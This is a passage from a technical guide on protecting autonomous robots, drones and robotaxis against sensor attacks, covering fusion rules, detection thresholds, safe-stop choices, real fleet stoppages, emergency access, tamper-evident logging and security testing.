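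The factor of two comes from comparing two possible explanations of the same readings. Suppose two states could each explain the readings if up to *q* sensors were wrong. At most 2*q* sensors are then wrong under one state or the other, so the rest must fit both. If those remaining sensors are enough to determine the state, the two states must be the same. If they aren't, an attacker can produce readings that fit two different states equally well, and the true state can't be calculated from them.

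Recovery is therefore impossible once half or more of the sensors are corrupted. Suppose a robot has three sources for its position along a street: a satellite receiver, a lidar scan matched to a map, and a camera that recognises shopfronts. The true position is 100 metres. If an attacker shifts the satellite position, the sources might give 130, 100 and 101. The average, about 110, is wrong by roughly 10 metres, but the middle value, 101, is nearly right. If the attacker shifts two sources, to 130 and 129, the middle value is 129, and the robot will reject its only uncorrupted source.

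With two more sources, such as radio beacons and dead reckoning, the robot can tolerate two false ones. If the sources give 99, 100, 101, 130 and 131, the middle value is still 101. Detecting a problem takes fewer honest sources than correcting it, because a single source that disagrees is enough to reveal it:

| Position sources | False ones the robot can correct | False ones it can detect |
|---|---|---|
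| Two | 0 | 1 |
| Three | 1 | 2 |
| Five | 2 | 4 |

More than half the sensors must be uncorrupted, but that isn't always enough. A robot with a satellite receiver, wheel sensors and a gyroscope has three sensors, but only the receiver gives a position without a known starting point. If we remove it and one other, the remaining sensor can't locate the robot. By the 2*q* rule, this robot isn't guaranteed to recover its position even if only one sensor is corrupted.

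The proof assumes a linear system, noise-free sensors, and an attacker who can reach the same set of sensors throughout. *A Satisfiability Modulo Theory Approach to Secure State Reconstruction* (2015) proves the same limit for a class of nonlinear systems. *Securing State Estimation Under Sensor and Actuator Attacks* (2019) extends it to attackers who also control some of the motors, and notes that a machine that has recovered its state can also identify the attack. However, according to *Secure State Estimation against Sensor Attacks in the Presence of Noise* (2015), the 2*q* condition guarantees exact recovery only when there is no noise. With real sensors, an attacker can still hide an error about as large as the noise.

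### Sensors that share a weakness count as one

The limit is a number of sensors, but an attack may affect several at once. Three satellite receivers on one robot will all accept the same false signals and then outvote an uncompromised lidar. Adding Galileo to GPS helps little if one transmitter can imitate both.

Suppose each of three position sources has a 1 percent chance of being false on a given trip. If the sources are independent, the chance that at least two are false is 0.03 percent. If one attack affects all three, that chance is 1 percent, the same as with a single source. The owner should therefore count how many sources each attack in the threat analysis would falsify. A radio transmitter can affect every satellite receiver, and a bright light can affect every camera that faces it.

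Using sensors with different hardware can remove a shared weakness. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) mention in *How Sensor Attacks Disrupt Autonomous Vehicles* that flight controllers such as Pixhawk contain several motion sensors with different resonant frequencies, so a tone that disturbs one may leave the others working.

Software can make one sensor depend on another that seems unrelated. A vehicle moves while its spinning lidar completes each scan, which distorts the scan, and some vehicles use satellite positions to correct this. On those vehicles, a false satellite position also distorts the lidar's point cloud. Zhang and colleagues doubt that the known attack of this kind is practical, because the attacker must know what the victim's lidar is recording. Even so, a lidar that relies on satellite data is not an independent check on that data.

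### What false alarms do to a working fleet

Even a very good detector raises many false alarms because it runs so often. A robot that makes ten checks a second for ten hours a day makes 360,000 checks. At one false alarm per 100,000 checks, that is 3.6 false alarms a day for each robot and 7,200 for a fleet of 2,000. If each robot is really attacked once a year, only about one alarm in 1,300 is real, and remote staff would soon stop taking the alarms seriously.

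The robot can wait for several positive checks in a row before it raises an alarm. The table is based on the assumptions that errors are independent and that each check during an attack has a 90 percent chance of detecting it. The last column shows how far the robot travels at 15 kilometres per hour before the alarm.

| Positive checks in a row | False alarms in a fleet of 2,000 | Average time to detection | Distance |
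|---|---|---|---|
| One | 7,200 a day | 0.11 seconds | 0.5 m |
| Two | One in two weeks | 0.23 seconds | 1.0 m |
| Three | One in 3,800 years | 0.37 seconds | 1.5 m |

The gain from a quarter-second delay is smaller than it looks because real errors cluster, as they do when glare hits a camera. A wheel that spins on wet leaves produces bad residuals for a second or more. If one in ten of the original alarms marks the start of such a disturbance, 720 alarms a day will remain across the fleet with either two or three checks. Waiting longer than the disturbance lasts would remove them, but in two seconds the robot travels more than 8 metres.

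Checking a sensor against a different kind of sensor is usually better than checking the same one more times. Wet leaves disturb the wheels but not the lidar, so the robot can ignore a wheel residual if the lidar still matches the map. Designers decide separately how strongly the robot should react to an alarm that nothing confirms.

### Detection and recovery in drones and rovers

Quinonez and colleagues built their detector, SAVIOR, around a better prediction model. They started from the known equations of flight instead of having an AI model learn how a drone moves, and used recorded missions to find the values that differ between drones, such as the thrust and drag of the rotors. A filter combines these equations with the motor commands to predict each sensor reading, and a cumulative-sum test checks the residuals. They used the same design for a small car, with simpler equations.

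In one test, SAVIOR detected a false GPS position within 0.2 seconds. In another, it took 0.1 seconds to detect a change to the car's camera picture that shifted the lane's apparent position by half a metre. The team injected the false data through software, so these tests do not show how easily someone could produce the same errors with radio or light.

The SAVIOR paper compares its method with an earlier one by Choi and colleagues, which used linear equations and added up errors in three-second windows. On the drone, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false alarm rate below 2 percent, while the older method needed a false alarm rate of about 40 percent to reach a similar detection rate. Under the older method, a 20-second stealthy attack on the altitude readings made the drone crash. Under SAVIOR, the same kind of attack had to be so small to avoid detection that the drone drifted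 slightly and then returned to its proper height.

A false-alarm rate of 2 percent is good for a comparison but too high for a working fleet. If it applied to every check, a machine making ten checks a second would raise a false alarm every five seconds on average. SAVIOR also raised false alarms in simulated wind gusts, because its equations assumed still air. Adding a wind sensor to the simulation reduced the problem, but the real test flights had no significant wind. A delivery robot would have similar trouble with slopes and unusually heavy orders. SAVIOR used about 5 percent of processor time on the drone and 2 percent on the car.

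*Autonomous Systems and IoT Security* (2021), from the UBC Dependable Systems Lab in Canada, also shows the dangers of an inaccurate model. The lab tested stealthy attacks on eight vehicle systems, three of them real vehicles, whose detectors compared the vehicle's behaviour with a model. The models were so inaccurate that the detectors needed high thresholds. An attacker could learn the thresholds and stay below them, and the detectors missed the attacks.

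SAVIOR only raises an alarm, but a drone in the air also needs a way to keep flying. The same group's PID-Piper runs two controllers in parallel. The normal one corrects errors based on sensor readings. The second is an AI model trained to produce sensible motor commands even when those readings are false. After an alarm, the drone or rover follows the second controller until the attack ends. This still depends on detecting the attack, although the group reports that the design also limits stealthy attacks.

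MARS, which Pajic describes, protects drones against sound attacks on their motion sensors. It estimates the drone's motion from rotor speeds, satellite positioning and the compass. After an alarm, the drone returns to a near-hover, brakes and then continues its flight using these other measurements. In an experiment, an attack overwhelmed the motion sensors for half a second every two seconds, and MARS repeatedly detected it and recovered. During the attack, its estimate of the drone's rotation was less accurate than normal but still usable.

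A drone can estimate its angle from rotor speeds for only a short time, because small errors build up. If one rotor pushes 0.5 newtons harder than the opposite one, and each sits 0.2 metres from the centre, they produce a turning force of 0.1 newton-metres. In a drone with a moment of inertia of 0.02 kilogram metres squared, this gives an angular acceleration of 5 radians per second squared. If the calculated acceleration is wrong by 2 percent, or 0.1 radians per second squared, the angle is off by 0.7 degrees after half a second, which a drone can tolerate. After ten seconds it is off by 286 degrees, so the drone needs other sensors to correct the estimate long before then.

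If the robot resumes using a sensor as soon as its residuals look normal, an attacker can switch the attack on and off and exploit each return to that sensor. A ten-second wait before resuming would have kept the motion sensors out of use throughout the MARS experiment. Leaving them out is safe only if the drone can fly on its other sensors for that long.

A detector also needs protection from the software it monitors. Horowitz, Beling and colleagues (2015), in *Security Engineering Project*, describe a monitor called Sentinel that runs on its own hardware beside a drone's autopilot. In October 2014 they tested it in live flights with simulated attacks on the flight route, the camera mount and the GPS position, which they shifted gradually. They reported that Sentinel protected the drone, but they had designed both the attacks and the defence.

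### Why many laboratory attacks don't reach the wheels

A false sensor reading is harmful only if its effects persist through the rest of the software. The software usually detects objects in the raw data, tracks them from one image to the next, predicts where they will go, and plans the machine's route. Zhang and colleagues analysed 121 papers and traced the effects of attacks through these stages to physical results such as a collision or sudden braking. Two experts separately drew a diagram of each attack and then settled their differences, so the results are informed judgements rather than measurements.

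They found several common obstacles:

- Fusion: another sensor may still detect what the attacked one misses. Only 4 of the 59 attacks on object detection or positioning had been tested against a system that combines sensors.
- Duration: trackers tolerate brief errors. If a false reading succeeds in 80 percent of pictures, independently each time, the chance of six successes in a row is only 26 percent.
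- Distance: an object has to seem close to cause hard braking, but nearby objects produce detailed images and dense point clouds, which are difficult to imitate. False lidar objects within 5 metres remain hard to create against modern sensors.
- Simplified test systems: Baidu's open-source driving software, Apollo, smooths the paths of objects and may not predict the movement of slow ones at all. An attack that makes a parked car seem about to move may therefore work on a researcher's test program but not on Apollo.

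The figure of 4 in 59 reflects how little researchers know about sensor fusion. An owner can't count the other 55 attacks as harmless, because they haven't been tested.

Tracking and prediction can also make an attack more effective. A tracker keeps an object in memory when it disappears for a few frames, so it can treat an intermittent false object as continuous. Prediction can then make the vehicle react to a false object that is still far away. If a false car appears 40 metres away and seems to approach at 7 metres per second, the vehicle may brake immediately because it predicts the car will be only 5 metres away in five seconds. The attacker doesn't have to imitate a nearby car, which is difficult, but the false car must move smoothly for long enough to be convincing.

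Zhang and colleagues tried three further paths on recorded driving data:

| Error they introduced | Effect |
|---|---|
| A car's label switched to "motorcycle" for half a second | The tracker dropped the car and its history, so the software made no prediction for it |
| Lidar data arrived one second late | The combined detector missed a vehicle 10 metres ahead |
| The vehicle's own position was wrong by less than a metre | The software predicted that another vehicle would accelerate towards it |

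These are single examples chosen to show that the paths exist, and no vehicle was driving. They suggest some simple checks. A tracker could keep an object's history when only its label changes, such as from car to motorcycle, since it is still the same object. The robot should also reject old sensor data. A car at 50 kilometres per hour moves 14 metres in one second, so combining a current picture with a second-old lidar scan puts the car in two places.

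### Whether fusion is a defence or another target

Sensor fusion, the combining of several sensors' data into one result, makes an attack harder if the attacker has to deceive more than one sensor. How many depends on the rule for combining them. With three sensors that look for obstacles, the possibilities are:

| The robot reports an obstacle if | Sensors needed to fake one | Sensors needed to hide one |
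|---|---|---|
| Any sensor detects it | 1 | 3 |
| At least two detect it | 2 | 2 |
| All three detect it | 3 | 1 |

If the robot stops when any one sensor detects an obstacle, adding sensors makes it less likely to miss an obstacle but gives an attacker more ways to stop it. If it stops only when every sensor detects the obstacle, adding sensors has the opposite effect. That rule is dangerous near people, because an attacker could hide a child by blinding one camera. Requiring two sensors to agree is a reasonable compromise if they have different weaknesses.

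Many fusion programs use weights instead of votes, and an attacker can exploit these too. A common method weights each source by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. If a satellite position is accurate to 1 metre and a lidar match to 0.1 metres, the satellite position gets about 1 percent of the weight, and an attacker who shifts it by 30 metres moves the result by only 30 centimetres. But on an open square with few walls to match, the lidar's error might rise to 3 metres. The satellite position then gets 90 percent of the weight, and the same shift moves the result by 27 metres.

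Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that begins when one sensor dominates the position estimate, then shifts the estimate far enough to take a vehicle off the road. The robot should therefore compare its position sources before averaging them. A difference of 30 metres between sources with errors of 1 and 3 metres is too large to be chance. A gradual shift is harder to catch, so the robot should also slow down or use another source when one sensor dominates.

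Another attack works because a single camera shows an object's direction better than its distance. If the camera sees a real car ahead, false lidar points anywhere along that line of sight can seem to belong to the car. Pajic reports that this attack defeated camera-lidar fusion in a simulation with Apollo by changing only the lidar data. In his tracking tests, a few corrupted pictures made a false car seem to accelerate towards the vehicle. Radar or a second camera could help by measuring the distance separately.

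Khan and colleagues go furthest in treating sensor fusion as a target. They argue that attackers can use redundancy against the vehicle, because a false object is more convincing when several sensors agree on it. Only 7 of the 48 studies in their 2026 review examined attacks on fusion, and several of those falsified just one sensor. Other studies recommended fusion as a remedy, often without testing whether it would stop the attack they had found.

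They tested this by adding a pedestrian to a recorded camera image and corresponding points to the lidar data. The detector reported the added pedestrian with 0.74 confidence, compared with 0.43 for a real car farther away. They inserted the data by computer, with perfect alignment, and did not shine anything at a sensor. They note that the infrared filters in car cameras would make the camera part of the attack much harder.

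The experiment shows less about fusion than it seems to. The limit on corrupted sensors already implies that no method can find the truth if an attacker controls both sensors. The paper also elsewhere lists the detector, PointPillars, as a lidar method, and the team reported no trial that falsified only the lidar data, so it is unclear whether the false camera picture made any difference.

Fusion is on balance a defence, but the attacks on weighting and on lines of sight show that a program designed for accuracy can still rely on false sensor data. A robot with only a satellite receiver would have been 30 metres off course in any surroundings, while the one with lidar was vulnerable mainly on the open square. Fusion makes a robot less safe only where any one sensor can trigger a harmful action by itself.

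Designers can preserve more of the benefit of cross-checking by choosing when to combine sensor data. Early fusion merges raw or lightly processed data before object detection, which can improve detection but leaves no separate results to compare. Late fusion processes each sensor's data separately and then combines the results. A robot that uses early fusion for driving can also run a small, separate obstacle detector on the lidar data alone and treat any serious disagreement between that detector and the fused system as a residual.

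## Choosing what the machine does when it suspects an attack

A robot has to choose a response when its sensors seriously disagree. If it stopped for every alarm, it would get very little done. Designers therefore use a graded response, in which the robot starts with minor steps it can undo and takes drastic ones only when the evidence is strong.

### How certain the robot should be

Let *p* be the probability that an attack is under way, *C* the cost of responding when there is none, and *B* the loss that the response prevents when there is one. On average, responding is worthwhile if

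*pB* > (1 − *p*)*C*, or *p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

The table applies this rule to a delivery robot. The amounts are illustrative, and each owner would have to replace them.

| Response | *C* | *B* | Respond if *p* exceeds | Can the robot undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log in more detail | €0.001 | €5 | 0.02% | Yes |
| Distrust one sensor | €0.10 | €10 | 1% | Yes, after its readings have stayed normal for a while |
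| Slow down | €0.50 | €10 | 5% | Yes, at once |
| Make a safe stop | €20 | €80 | 20% | Usually, but it may need a visit |
| Refuse commands | €50 | €100 | 33% | Only if it still accepts someone's order to resume |
| Erase keys | €900 | €300 | 75% | No, a workshop has to install new ones |

If only one alarm in 1,300 is real, as in the earlier false-alarm example, *p* is 0.08 percent after a single alarm, which justifies only a detailed log. These thresholds apply to suspicion alone, but a robot that can't see the pavement has to slow down or stop whatever the cause.

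Refusing commands makes sense if someone may have stolen the backend's keys, but a robot that refuses every command also locks out its owner. It should still accept an order to resume if the order is signed with a separate key that the owner keeps offline.

Designers can add a milder step before erasure, in which the robot locks its stored data by deleting the storage key but keeps the key that proves its identity. The backend returns the storage key once staff have checked what happened. If a false lock costs €25, mostly because the robot stops working, and a justified one saves €250, locking is worthwhile when the probability of an attack is above about 9 percent. The robot can therefore lock its data at a much lower probability of attack than it would need to erase everything. The backend's copies of the storage keys need strong protection, and the method works poorly for a sensing station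 that is rarely online.

### Where a safe stop is safe

California DMV's *Express Terms* (2026), the last public draft of the state's rules for driverless vehicles, defines a minimal risk condition as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition does not mention where the vehicle stops. Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the industry's own definition needs a minimum standard. Smith adds that a car that waits for remote help in a live traffic lane, where a human driver would not, arguably belongs in a lower class of automation.

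| Machine | Better way to stop | Remaining danger |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless taxi | Leave the traffic lane, then park | It may have to drive some distance with a suspect sensor |
| Survey drone | Land at a site chosen before the flight | A false position moves the landing site |
| Delivery robot | Wait at the edge of a busy, well-lit pavement | Two people can carry it off |
| Sensing station | Keep measuring but refuse commands | Nobody may come for months |

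A drone with four minutes of battery left at 15 metres per second can fly 3.6 kilometres, so its planners need a landing site within that distance everywhere on the route. If the drone can't rely on its satellite receiver and its dead reckoning is accurate to 2 percent of the distance flown, it could land up to 72 metres off target, so the site must extend at least that far from the target point in every direction.

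An aircraft may not have to land if only one function is suspect. Mobility Engineering Technology described a design from Cranfield University in 2015 that stores a separate safe state for each software function. When a function breaks its rules, a monitor isolates it and recommends the matching safe state. The rules depend on the mission, so sending video may be normal on one leg of a flight but forbidden on another, where the radio signal could reveal the aircraft.

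Stopping may be the wrong response for a delivery robot on a dark street, because a thief may have triggered the alarm to make it stop there. If the readings from its other sensors still agree, it can continue at 3 kilometres per hour and reach a shop 60 metres away in 72 seconds. It is no harder to grab at that speed than when stopped, but it will end up near witnesses. If its position estimate is unreliable, it should stop immediately.

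### When whole fleets stopped

During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, Waymo's taxis stopped 1,593 times. Just over 800 taxis entered the affected area, according to The Voice of San Francisco, so some stopped more than once. SFCTA (2026), the county's transport authority, reports that people had to retrieve vehicles at least 63 times. Stalled taxis delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires.

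The taxis could treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says they crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But the software sometimes asked a remote agent for confirmation, and these requests backed up. Over eleven hours, 7,000 crossings average about 11 a minute, which should not have overwhelmed some 70 agents, even though they also served other cities. The delays must have come from a sudden surge, slow handling or both. If 800 taxis ask for help at once and each request takes a minute, the last taxi waits about 11 minutes for one of the 70 agents.

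Waiting taxis can also block others, which then send help requests too. Smith noticed in pictures from that evening that robotaxis were blocking one another, and suggests that staff may have to free particular vehicles first. A queue that handles each vehicle separately can't prioritize those vehicles.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that Waymo should have suspended service as soon as its vehicles had trouble. A Waymo manager later told city supervisors that the company had kept going so that passengers would reach their destinations. An owner can meet both aims by refusing new trips at the first sign of trouble and letting current ones finish.

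The next large stoppage was in Wuhan on 31 March 2026, when at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go taxis stopped in the road, according to Firstpost. Caixin Global (2026) reports minor collisions and passengers stranded on an expressway. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) quotes an account of one passenger who opened the door and walked away. Another passenger was stuck on an elevated road for nearly two hours until traffic police arrived, according to 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026).

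According to the second of these Chinese reports, the taxis stopped where they were because they lost their connection to Baidu's servers. Police mentioned only a system failure, and FintecDaily noted in September that Baidu had still not published the cause. If the lost connection was the cause, someone with a jammer could stop the taxis on one street in the same way. The final draft of a Chinese national standard would require vehicles to cope on their own when the connection or remote help fails. *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis* (San Vicente, 2026) reports that China suspended its authorisation of robotaxis for several months and restored it in July.

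A stopped machine also keeps using power. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo taxis ran out of charge and blocked traffic in San Francisco around 4 July 2026. A delivery robot with 500 watt-hours left and electronics that draw 100 watts can wait for five hours. It should switch off its driving computer well before then to save power for its alarm and radio.

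Waymo changed its software after the power cut, but on 18 November 2026 it paused service in San Francisco again, this time because several taxis had got stuck on flooded streets (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). None of these accounts mentions an attacker, but they show how much disruption an attacker could cause by triggering a fleet's safe stop. Because the next cause is hard to predict, an owner needs a rule that works whatever the cause, such as sending out no more robots once 2 percent of the fleet has stopped unexpectedly.

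### When a cheap trick triggers the response

In July 2023, a group called Safe Street Rebel immobilised driverless taxis in San Francisco by placing traffic cones on their bonnets. On its best night that week it stopped about ten, sometimes the same one more than once, according to Mission Local (2023). The activists found their cones on the street. They said company crews could arrive in as little as ten minutes, so if placing a cone takes ten seconds, the taxi was out of service for at least 60 times as long as it took to stop it.

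Sources differ on what it took to free a robotaxi stopped by a traffic cone. KQED's *SF Activists Protest, Immobilize Driverless Cars With Traffic Cones* (2023) says the vehicle didn't move until someone removed the cone, while KSL TV's *San Francisco activists use orange cones to thwart robotaxis* (2023) says a technician had to reset it. Waymo called the use of cones vandalism and said the activists misunderstood how its vehicles work.

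*Too Afraid to Drive* (2022) calls this kind of attack a semantic denial of service. The attacker makes the planning software so cautious that the vehicle makes little progress or never arrives. The study focuses on excessive caution because developers tend to choose the conservative option to avoid any safety incident. Making the software less cautious would also weaken its protection of pedestrians.

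| Remedy | How it would work with a cone | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit | After two minutes, the taxi looks for a way to continue | The hazard may be real, and the attacker can return |
| Second evidence | The taxi checks whether the cone is on its bonnet or on the road, and whether there are other signs of roadworks | The attacker can add more cones |
| Remote review | An agent looks at the pictures and decides | It fails if the link is down or the queue is long |

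The vehicle should look for second evidence first, because this takes seconds and needs no staff. Remote review is better for tricks that nobody foresaw, but it can quickly become overloaded, as happened during the power cut. A time limit is useful as a last resort if it only allows a taxi to creep to the kerb, not to drive off with a cone in front of its sensors.

The owner can also look for patterns. If robots stop three times in a week at the same corner for no clear reason, the backend can route them around it and flag it for someone to visit.

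A trick that triggers erasure is much worse. Each erased robot costs the owner €900, so a vandal who tricks ten robots in a night costs the owner €9,000. This is another reason to require evidence of entry before erasing keys.

### Letting the right people in

Some people who stop or open a machine are trying to help. The Star's *Robotaxi riders are falling asleep, sparking frantic 911 calls* (2026) describes Los Angeles firefighters opening a robotaxi to check on a passenger who had fallen asleep. Police may need to move a vehicle, repairers have to reach its electronics, and crash investigators want its recordings.

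Under rules California adopted on 28 April 2026, autonomous vehicle companies must respond to first responders' calls within 30 seconds and provide access to manual override systems, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). During the San Francisco power cut, emergency staff called Waymo's hotline 31 times, and one person spent 53 minutes on hold.

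Local officials can also declare an emergency zone, and companies then have two minutes to direct their fleets out of it. A forged declaration could clear a district of taxis, so companies have to authenticate the sender.

The draft rules require each maker to publish a plan explaining how to approach the vehicle, disconnect its power and get it off the road. Thieves can read the plan too, so any control it describes must do little harm if misused.

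| Way in | Best suited to | Works without a network? | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical stop control | Anyone who needs the machine to stay still | Yes | Pranksters and thieves can use it |
| Short-lived credential | Repairers and police | Yes, if issued beforehand | Someone deceives or bribes the issuer |
| Two-party release | Owners and investigators who need recordings | Yes, once they have the storage | One party refuses or loses its part |

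A physical stop control should only cut power to the motors, not open a lid or release data. Someone has to be beside the machine to use it, unlike the stop control on the Vision 60, which anyone on the robot's Wi-Fi could reach. If the machine is too heavy to lift, strangers also need a way to release its brakes. Two firefighters can lift a delivery robot out of an ambulance's path, but they can't lift a two-tonne taxi.

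A short-lived credential is a signed statement that lets a named repairer perform certain actions on one robot for, say, four hours. If someone steals it, the damage is limited to that robot and that period. A universal key for emergency crews would have the same weakness as a key shared by a whole fleet. If 500 fire stations each have a 1 percent chance of losing their copy in a year, the chance that at least one copy is lost is more than 99 percent.

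Two-party release splits a key into two parts, both of which are needed to recover it. Suppose the key to one day's recordings is 1011. The owner receives a random number, 0110, and an accident authority receives 1101, which has a 1 wherever the key and the random number differ. Comparing the two parts in the same way restores the key. Either part alone is compatible with every possible key, so it reveals nothing about the real one. If each day has a new key, releasing the key for the day of a crash doesn't expose recordings from other days.

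The case for locking everyone out is that a chip can't tell a police officer from a thief who holds the same credential. Every exception also adds code that may have flaws and people an attacker can deceive. But a locked machine with no guaranteed way in can delay an ambulance or trap a passenger, and its owner may be unable to repair it if the maker goes out of business.

In their Chaos Computer Club talk, the researchers who broke into Tesla's Autopilot made another argument for entry, that investigators need crash recordings. But breaking in is a poor substitute for planned access. It exposes code and keys along with the video, and a company could dispute a recording from a computer that someone else fully controlled.

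Designers can avoid much of the conflict by setting a separate permission for each action. Stopping the machine requires no secret, repairing it requires a credential, and accessing its recordings requires two parties. None of these actions requires the keys that sign updates or start the computer, so those keys can stay locked to everyone.

### Keeping a record that survives the attack

Investigators also need to know that nobody has edited the record. The robot can link its log entries with a hash, as measured boot does with programs, so that changing or removing an entry alters every later hash. A thief who controls the robot could recalculate them all, so the robot regularly signs the latest hash and sends it to the backend. With a 32-byte hash and a 64-byte signature every ten seconds, this takes about 350 kilobytes in a ten-hour day. The thief can still falsify later entries, but investigators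 can detect changes to any entry covered by a hash the backend already has.

The owner may have reasons to hide or alter the record too. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a judge reprimanded Waymo for initially refusing to disclose the number of stoppages during the power cut, which the company called a trade secret. California's new rules require companies to report when their vehicles become immobilised. For stronger evidence, the robot could also send its hashes to an independent party, so that later changes could be detected without that party seeing the log.

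Erasing keys could make the stored log unreadable when the owner needs it most. Public-key encryption avoids this. The robot encrypts each recording with a fresh key, encrypts that key with a public key whose private half is never on board, and then deletes the unencrypted copy of the fresh key. Neither the robot nor a thief can then read the old recordings. If someone recovers the storage after erasure, the owner can still decrypt them, alone or with the accident authority. If the robot never comes back, the owner has only what it uploaded.

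### A blinded camera, then a lifted lid

Suppose a delivery robot is on a street at dusk when the image from its front camera turns white. Low sun, headlights and dirt cause most such events, so we can put the odds of an attack at 1 to 1,000. For each new piece of evidence, we multiply the odds by how likely that evidence is during an attack divided by how likely it is otherwise.

| Event | Odds of an attack | Probability | Response |
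|---|---|---|---|
| The camera turns white | 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% | Log in detail; ignore the camera and slow down, because it can't see |
| The service lid opens without a credential | 2 to 1 | 67% | Stop, refuse commands, lock the stored data and send an alarm |
| The mesh around the electronics breaks | 200 to 1 | 99.5% | Erase all keys |

For the second row, we assume that someone opens the lid soon afterwards in 20 percent of attacks but in only 1 in 10,000 innocent cases, such as a faulty switch. The ratio of 2,000 raises the odds of an attack to 2 to 1, which is still too low to justify erasing the keys. For the third row, we assume that a broken mesh is 100 times as likely in an attack as in an innocent case.

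The alarm should send the most important data first, since the thief may cut the link at any moment. Over a 5-megabit-per-second link, the robot's position and the latest hash take less than a millisecond to send, a 100-kilobyte picture takes 0.16 seconds, and thirty seconds of video recorded at 4 megabits per second takes 24 seconds. When the mesh breaks, the robot signs a final log entry and tries to send it, but it erases the keys within a second even if nobody has confirmed receipt, because a jammer could otherwise delay the erasure indefinitely.

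The calculation assumes the three events are independent, but a car hitting the robot can blind the camera, open the lid and tear the mesh all at once. The robot will then probably erase its keys by mistake. This adds little to the cost of the collision, and investigators can still read the encrypted recordings if the storage survives.

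## Testing the protection and showing that it meets the rules

The owner has to have someone test whether the robot erases its keys when the mesh breaks and rejects old firmware, because a design document can't show this. It is best to start with tests for the faults that are quickest to find. A reviewer can discover an open debug port in an afternoon, while a laboratory may need months to attack the chip behind it.

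### From a design review to a staged theft

The limits in this example programme suit a delivery robot, and other owners would have to set their own.

| Stage | What the testers do | The robot passes if |
|---|---|---|
| Design review | Compare the threat analysis and the lists of keys and interfaces with a finished robot | The lists are complete, and every serious threat has a defence and a later test |
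| Bench attacks on chips | Try faults and side channels on the chips that hold keys | They get no key and run no unsigned program in 90 chip-days |
| Interfaces | Send forged, replayed and unauthorised commands to each one | It rejects and logs them all |
| Updates | Offer altered, expired, old and mismatched files, and cut the power during installation | It installs none of them and always restarts with working software |
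| Sensors | Disturb each sensor while the robot drives on a closed course | It stays in its permitted area, hits nothing and stops within 5 metres if it can't see |
| Staged theft | Keep a working robot for six weeks | Nothing they extract works on another robot, and the owner blocks the stolen one within an hour of its disappearance |

For the interface stage, testers need valid accounts as well as an outsider's tools, or they would miss flaws like the one in the Shark vacuums. Eight interfaces, four kinds of account and ten commands make 320 combinations, which a program can retest for every software release.

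Random power cuts are an inefficient way to test updates. If an installation takes five minutes and has one dangerous second, each random cut has a 1 in 300 chance of hitting it, so testers need about 900 cuts for a 95 percent chance of hitting it. They should also aim cuts at the steps where the robot changes its start-up marker or raises its anti-rollback counter.

For the sensor stage, testers also have to run the robot over the same course without an attack. A robot that stops every few metres would pass all the attack runs, and one that often misses a dummy pedestrian even without an attack has a problem unrelated to security. Sending false satellite signals through the air is illegal in most countries without permission, so testers usually work in a shielded hall or feed the signals into the receiver by cable. The cable bypasses the antennas, so this method can't test a defence that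 compares the directions signals come from.

Tests should cover the robot's response to an attack as well as its alarm. Tsai and colleagues built their model car to switch from a compromised program to a verified backup, and tested this with altered camera software and with a blinded camera. The car finds altered files, including AI model weights, by hashing them periodically. If such a check runs once a minute, a vehicle moving at 15 kilometres per hour could travel up to 250 metres under an altered AI model before the check finds it. Testers should therefore alter the model just after a check, to test the longest delay.

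The robot in the staged theft should have the same settings as the rest of the fleet, and the staff who watch the fleet shouldn't know when the theft will happen. The testers also need a second robot to practise on, since a real thief could get one. At the end, they close the stolen robot and return it, and depot staff have to notice that someone has opened it.

### What a passed test shows

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, the chance that *n* independent attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual upper limit at 95 percent confidence is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

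*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

| Attempts without a success | Highest success rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An attack that fails in all thirty test attempts could still have a success rate of almost 10 percent. At that rate, a thief who can try it ten times would have a 63 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

For attacks on chips, 30 attempts are far too few. The fault that broke Tesla's Hardware 4 worked about once in 206 attempts, so that chip would have passed a 30-attempt test 86 percent of the time, even though an attacker needs only six seconds on average to succeed. It is better to measure these tests in time than in attempts. If no attack succeeds during a test, the testers can rule out, with 95 percent confidence, only attacks that would succeed more than three times on average in that period. After one day without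 a success, an attack that works every eight hours on average is still possible. To show that an attack takes at least 30 days on average, the testers need 90 chip-days without a success, for instance nine chips for ten days each.

These calculations assume independent attempts. Thirty runs with one robot on one sunny afternoon may provide little more evidence than a single run, because they all share the same light and camera. Ten runs on each of three robots at different times of day would be more informative.

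An attack may fail because the testers carried it out badly, so a robot could pass a test only because a laser was misaligned. Before testing a defence, the testers should show that their attack works on a robot with that defence switched off.

The result also applies only to the attacks the testers tried. They can't use those 30 attempts to calculate the chance that an attack invented next year will work.

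### Laboratories, red teams and prizes

| Method | What it reveals | What it costs | What it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory certification | Whether a defined product meets a published list of requirements | Often a six-figure sum and many months | Anything outside the product's defined boundary |
| Hired red team | How weaknesses in different parts combine | Four people for six weeks at €1,000 a day each come to €120,000 | Methods the team doesn't know |
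| Public prize | Methods that neither the maker nor its testers foresaw | The prize, if anyone wins, plus staff to check entries | Attacks worth more than the prize, or that need rare equipment |

Offering a prize for breaking the protection works well for a chip, because a company can mail chips to a thousand people, which it can't do with robots. Raspberry Pi's RP2350 challenge showed how well this works for chips.

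A red team is the best choice for testing the whole robot because it combines methods, as a real thief would. The owner should give the team the design documents and source code, as DARPA did with its drones. A thief has no deadline, but a red team without this information could spend four of its six weeks working out the circuit board and have only two left to attack it.

### What a chip's certificate covers

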